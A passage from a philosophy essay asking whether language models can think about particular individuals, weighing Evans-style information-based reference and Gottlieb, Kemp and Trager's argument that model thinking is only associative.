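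A language model could show sensitivity of this kind. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that the date of death in its biography of Hanley the swimmer came from a page about the other Hanley. A model with a working substitute for the aim would drop the date and anything inferred from it, such as the swimmer's age at death, and keep the rest. A model that accepts any correction might do the same, so the user could also make a false complaint about a date that plainly came from a page on the swimmer and see whether the model keeps it. Stronger evidence would be an internal state that records which person each fact came from and changes the model's answers when researchers alter it.

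People's readiness to say what a chatbot "has in mind" is much weaker evidence. In Evans's example, a receptionist tells a man that he wants to see Mr X, though the man may never have heard of Mr X. In a similar example from Grush, scout bees choose a hollow log for a new hive, and experimenters replace it with another before the colony arrives. People would naturally say that the bees wanted to move to the original log, whether or not a colony can want one log in particular.

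Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, put more trust in such descriptions. They compare a chatbot to a lifelong pen pal we have never met. If the pen pal's letters were coherent and engaged, we would credit the writer with a mind unless we had a special reason not to. They propose treating language models similarly, at least for mental states that require little of whatever has them, such as beliefs and desires, while being more careful about consciousness. A model's aim to answer questions about the right Peano could be such a desire. Lederman and Mahowald think that models' use of invented names is some evidence that they have intentions in a similarly undemanding sense.

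This seems a reasonable place to start, but the examples of the receptionist and the bees show that such descriptions can be natural whether or not they are true. The experiment with the two Hanleys avoids this problem because it tests whether the source affects the model's answers.

Sainsbury would require less. Evans imagined a blindfolded person who points towards a group of people and says, "That person is F." He suggested that the words might refer to whoever is in line with the finger even though the speaker isn't thinking of anyone in particular. Sainsbury replies that having pointed at someone is enough for the speaker to think of that person, since the speaker can go on to wonder, "Did I point at Paul?" This is convincing because the speaker can wonder about things, but it doesn't help when we are trying to establish whether a system can wonder.

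### Inference and association

On Openshaw's reading, Evans also required a thinker's judgements to be rationally sensitive to the body of information behind them. If Alice learns that the ginger cat was eating ten minutes ago, this should count against her judgement that he is hungry. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue that language models probably lack this sensitivity. Gottlieb and his colleagues assume for the sake of argument that models have mental states that represent the world, and conclude that if models think, their thinking is probably only associative.

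Gottlieb and colleagues are replying to Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang, who argued that models would have to be rational to think, and are not. They answer that someone who reasons badly is still reasoning, and therefore thinking. But a model might make no inferences at all, in which case it would be neither rational nor irrational. In an inference, one belief supports another, as when a person who believes that it rained last night infers that the ground is wet. This differs from association, in which one thought brings another to mind without supporting it, as the thought of Paris may bring France to mind.

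To tell the two apart, Gottlieb and colleagues look at what can break the connection. Someone who has vomited after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, may feel sick at the smell of it for years, even after learning that the fish had poison on it. Telling them so doesn't help. Two other methods can work. In extinction, one thing repeatedly occurs without the other, as when a dog hears a bell many times and gets no food. In counterconditioning, one of the things acquires an opposite value, as when a shock collar teaches a dog not to leave the yard. If only these methods directly change a connection, and reasons do not, it is probably an association. They then go through the ways in which people change what a model does:

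- Further training on text is extinction. A model that has trained only on "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will follow "sleep" with "furiously", until training on Wikipedia supplies enough other continuations.
- Fine-tuning on people's ratings is counterconditioning. If raters give low scores to "that's a stupid question", the model stops producing it.
- Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of tokens more random, is too indirect to count. It is like an electrode that makes someone think of food whenever they try to solve an equation.
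- Chatting is the hard case, because a user can give a model what look like reasons, and the model's answers change.

If a prompt pairs 1 with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, a model can work out that 4 goes with 9. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that this looks like learning, and not much like learning by association. But they deny that the model is responding to a reason, because they argue that one has to believe a reason to act for it. A model's beliefs, if it has any, are in its weights, and chatting doesn't change them. So a user who types "Baltimore is not in Texas" can't give the model a new belief.

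This is the weakest part of their argument. They count passing judgements as thoughts, alongside standing beliefs, and a passing judgement could be a pattern of activation. A person with severe amnesia may form no lasting memories and still follow an argument, change their mind, and answer differently for the rest of the conversation. It would be odd to say that such a person had not responded to a reason. Lutefisk was a good example of association because telling people about the poison makes no difference, but telling a model about Baltimore often does.

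Gottlieb and colleagues also make the more cautious claim that chatting at best leaves our evidence unchanged. That would not make association the probable answer, because the other methods could also change a system that makes inferences. For example, a teacher's red marks can lead a child to adopt the correct rule for long division, and the child then reasons with that rule.

They set aside evidence from what models can do, such as playing chess or writing code. They point out that seeing requires inferences about the scene, but the visual system makes these inferences, not the person. Some part of a model might likewise make inferences that the model itself doesn't. The distinction is fair for people, because we have a fairly good idea of which mental activities are the person's own, but nobody has shown where to draw that line in a language model.

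Association probably explains some of the mistakes models make. Grzankowski and colleagues describe a memory experiment in which people study a list of words such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", and later report with confidence that it included "sleep", which it didn't. Some of what models make up looks similar. But these mistakes don't show that models never reason, just as the experiment doesn't show that people never do.

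If Gottlieb and colleagues are right, models may still have thoughts about Peano, but not information-based ones. They assume that association doesn't attribute a property to anything. Associating "unscrupulous" with "lawyer" isn't the same as judging that lawyers are unscrupulous, and a link from "Peano" to "Italian" likewise wouldn't be a thought that Peano was Italian. They allow that associations could connect complete thoughts, so a model might think that Peano was Italian and pass from that thought to another. Its information about Peano would then trigger its thoughts but not govern them, and Evans required that it govern them. Their argument is strongest for recall, since nothing a user types can change what the weights store about Peano. It is much weaker for a passage in the prompt, because a user can explain that the writer confused Peano with a colleague, and the model can revise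 its answers.
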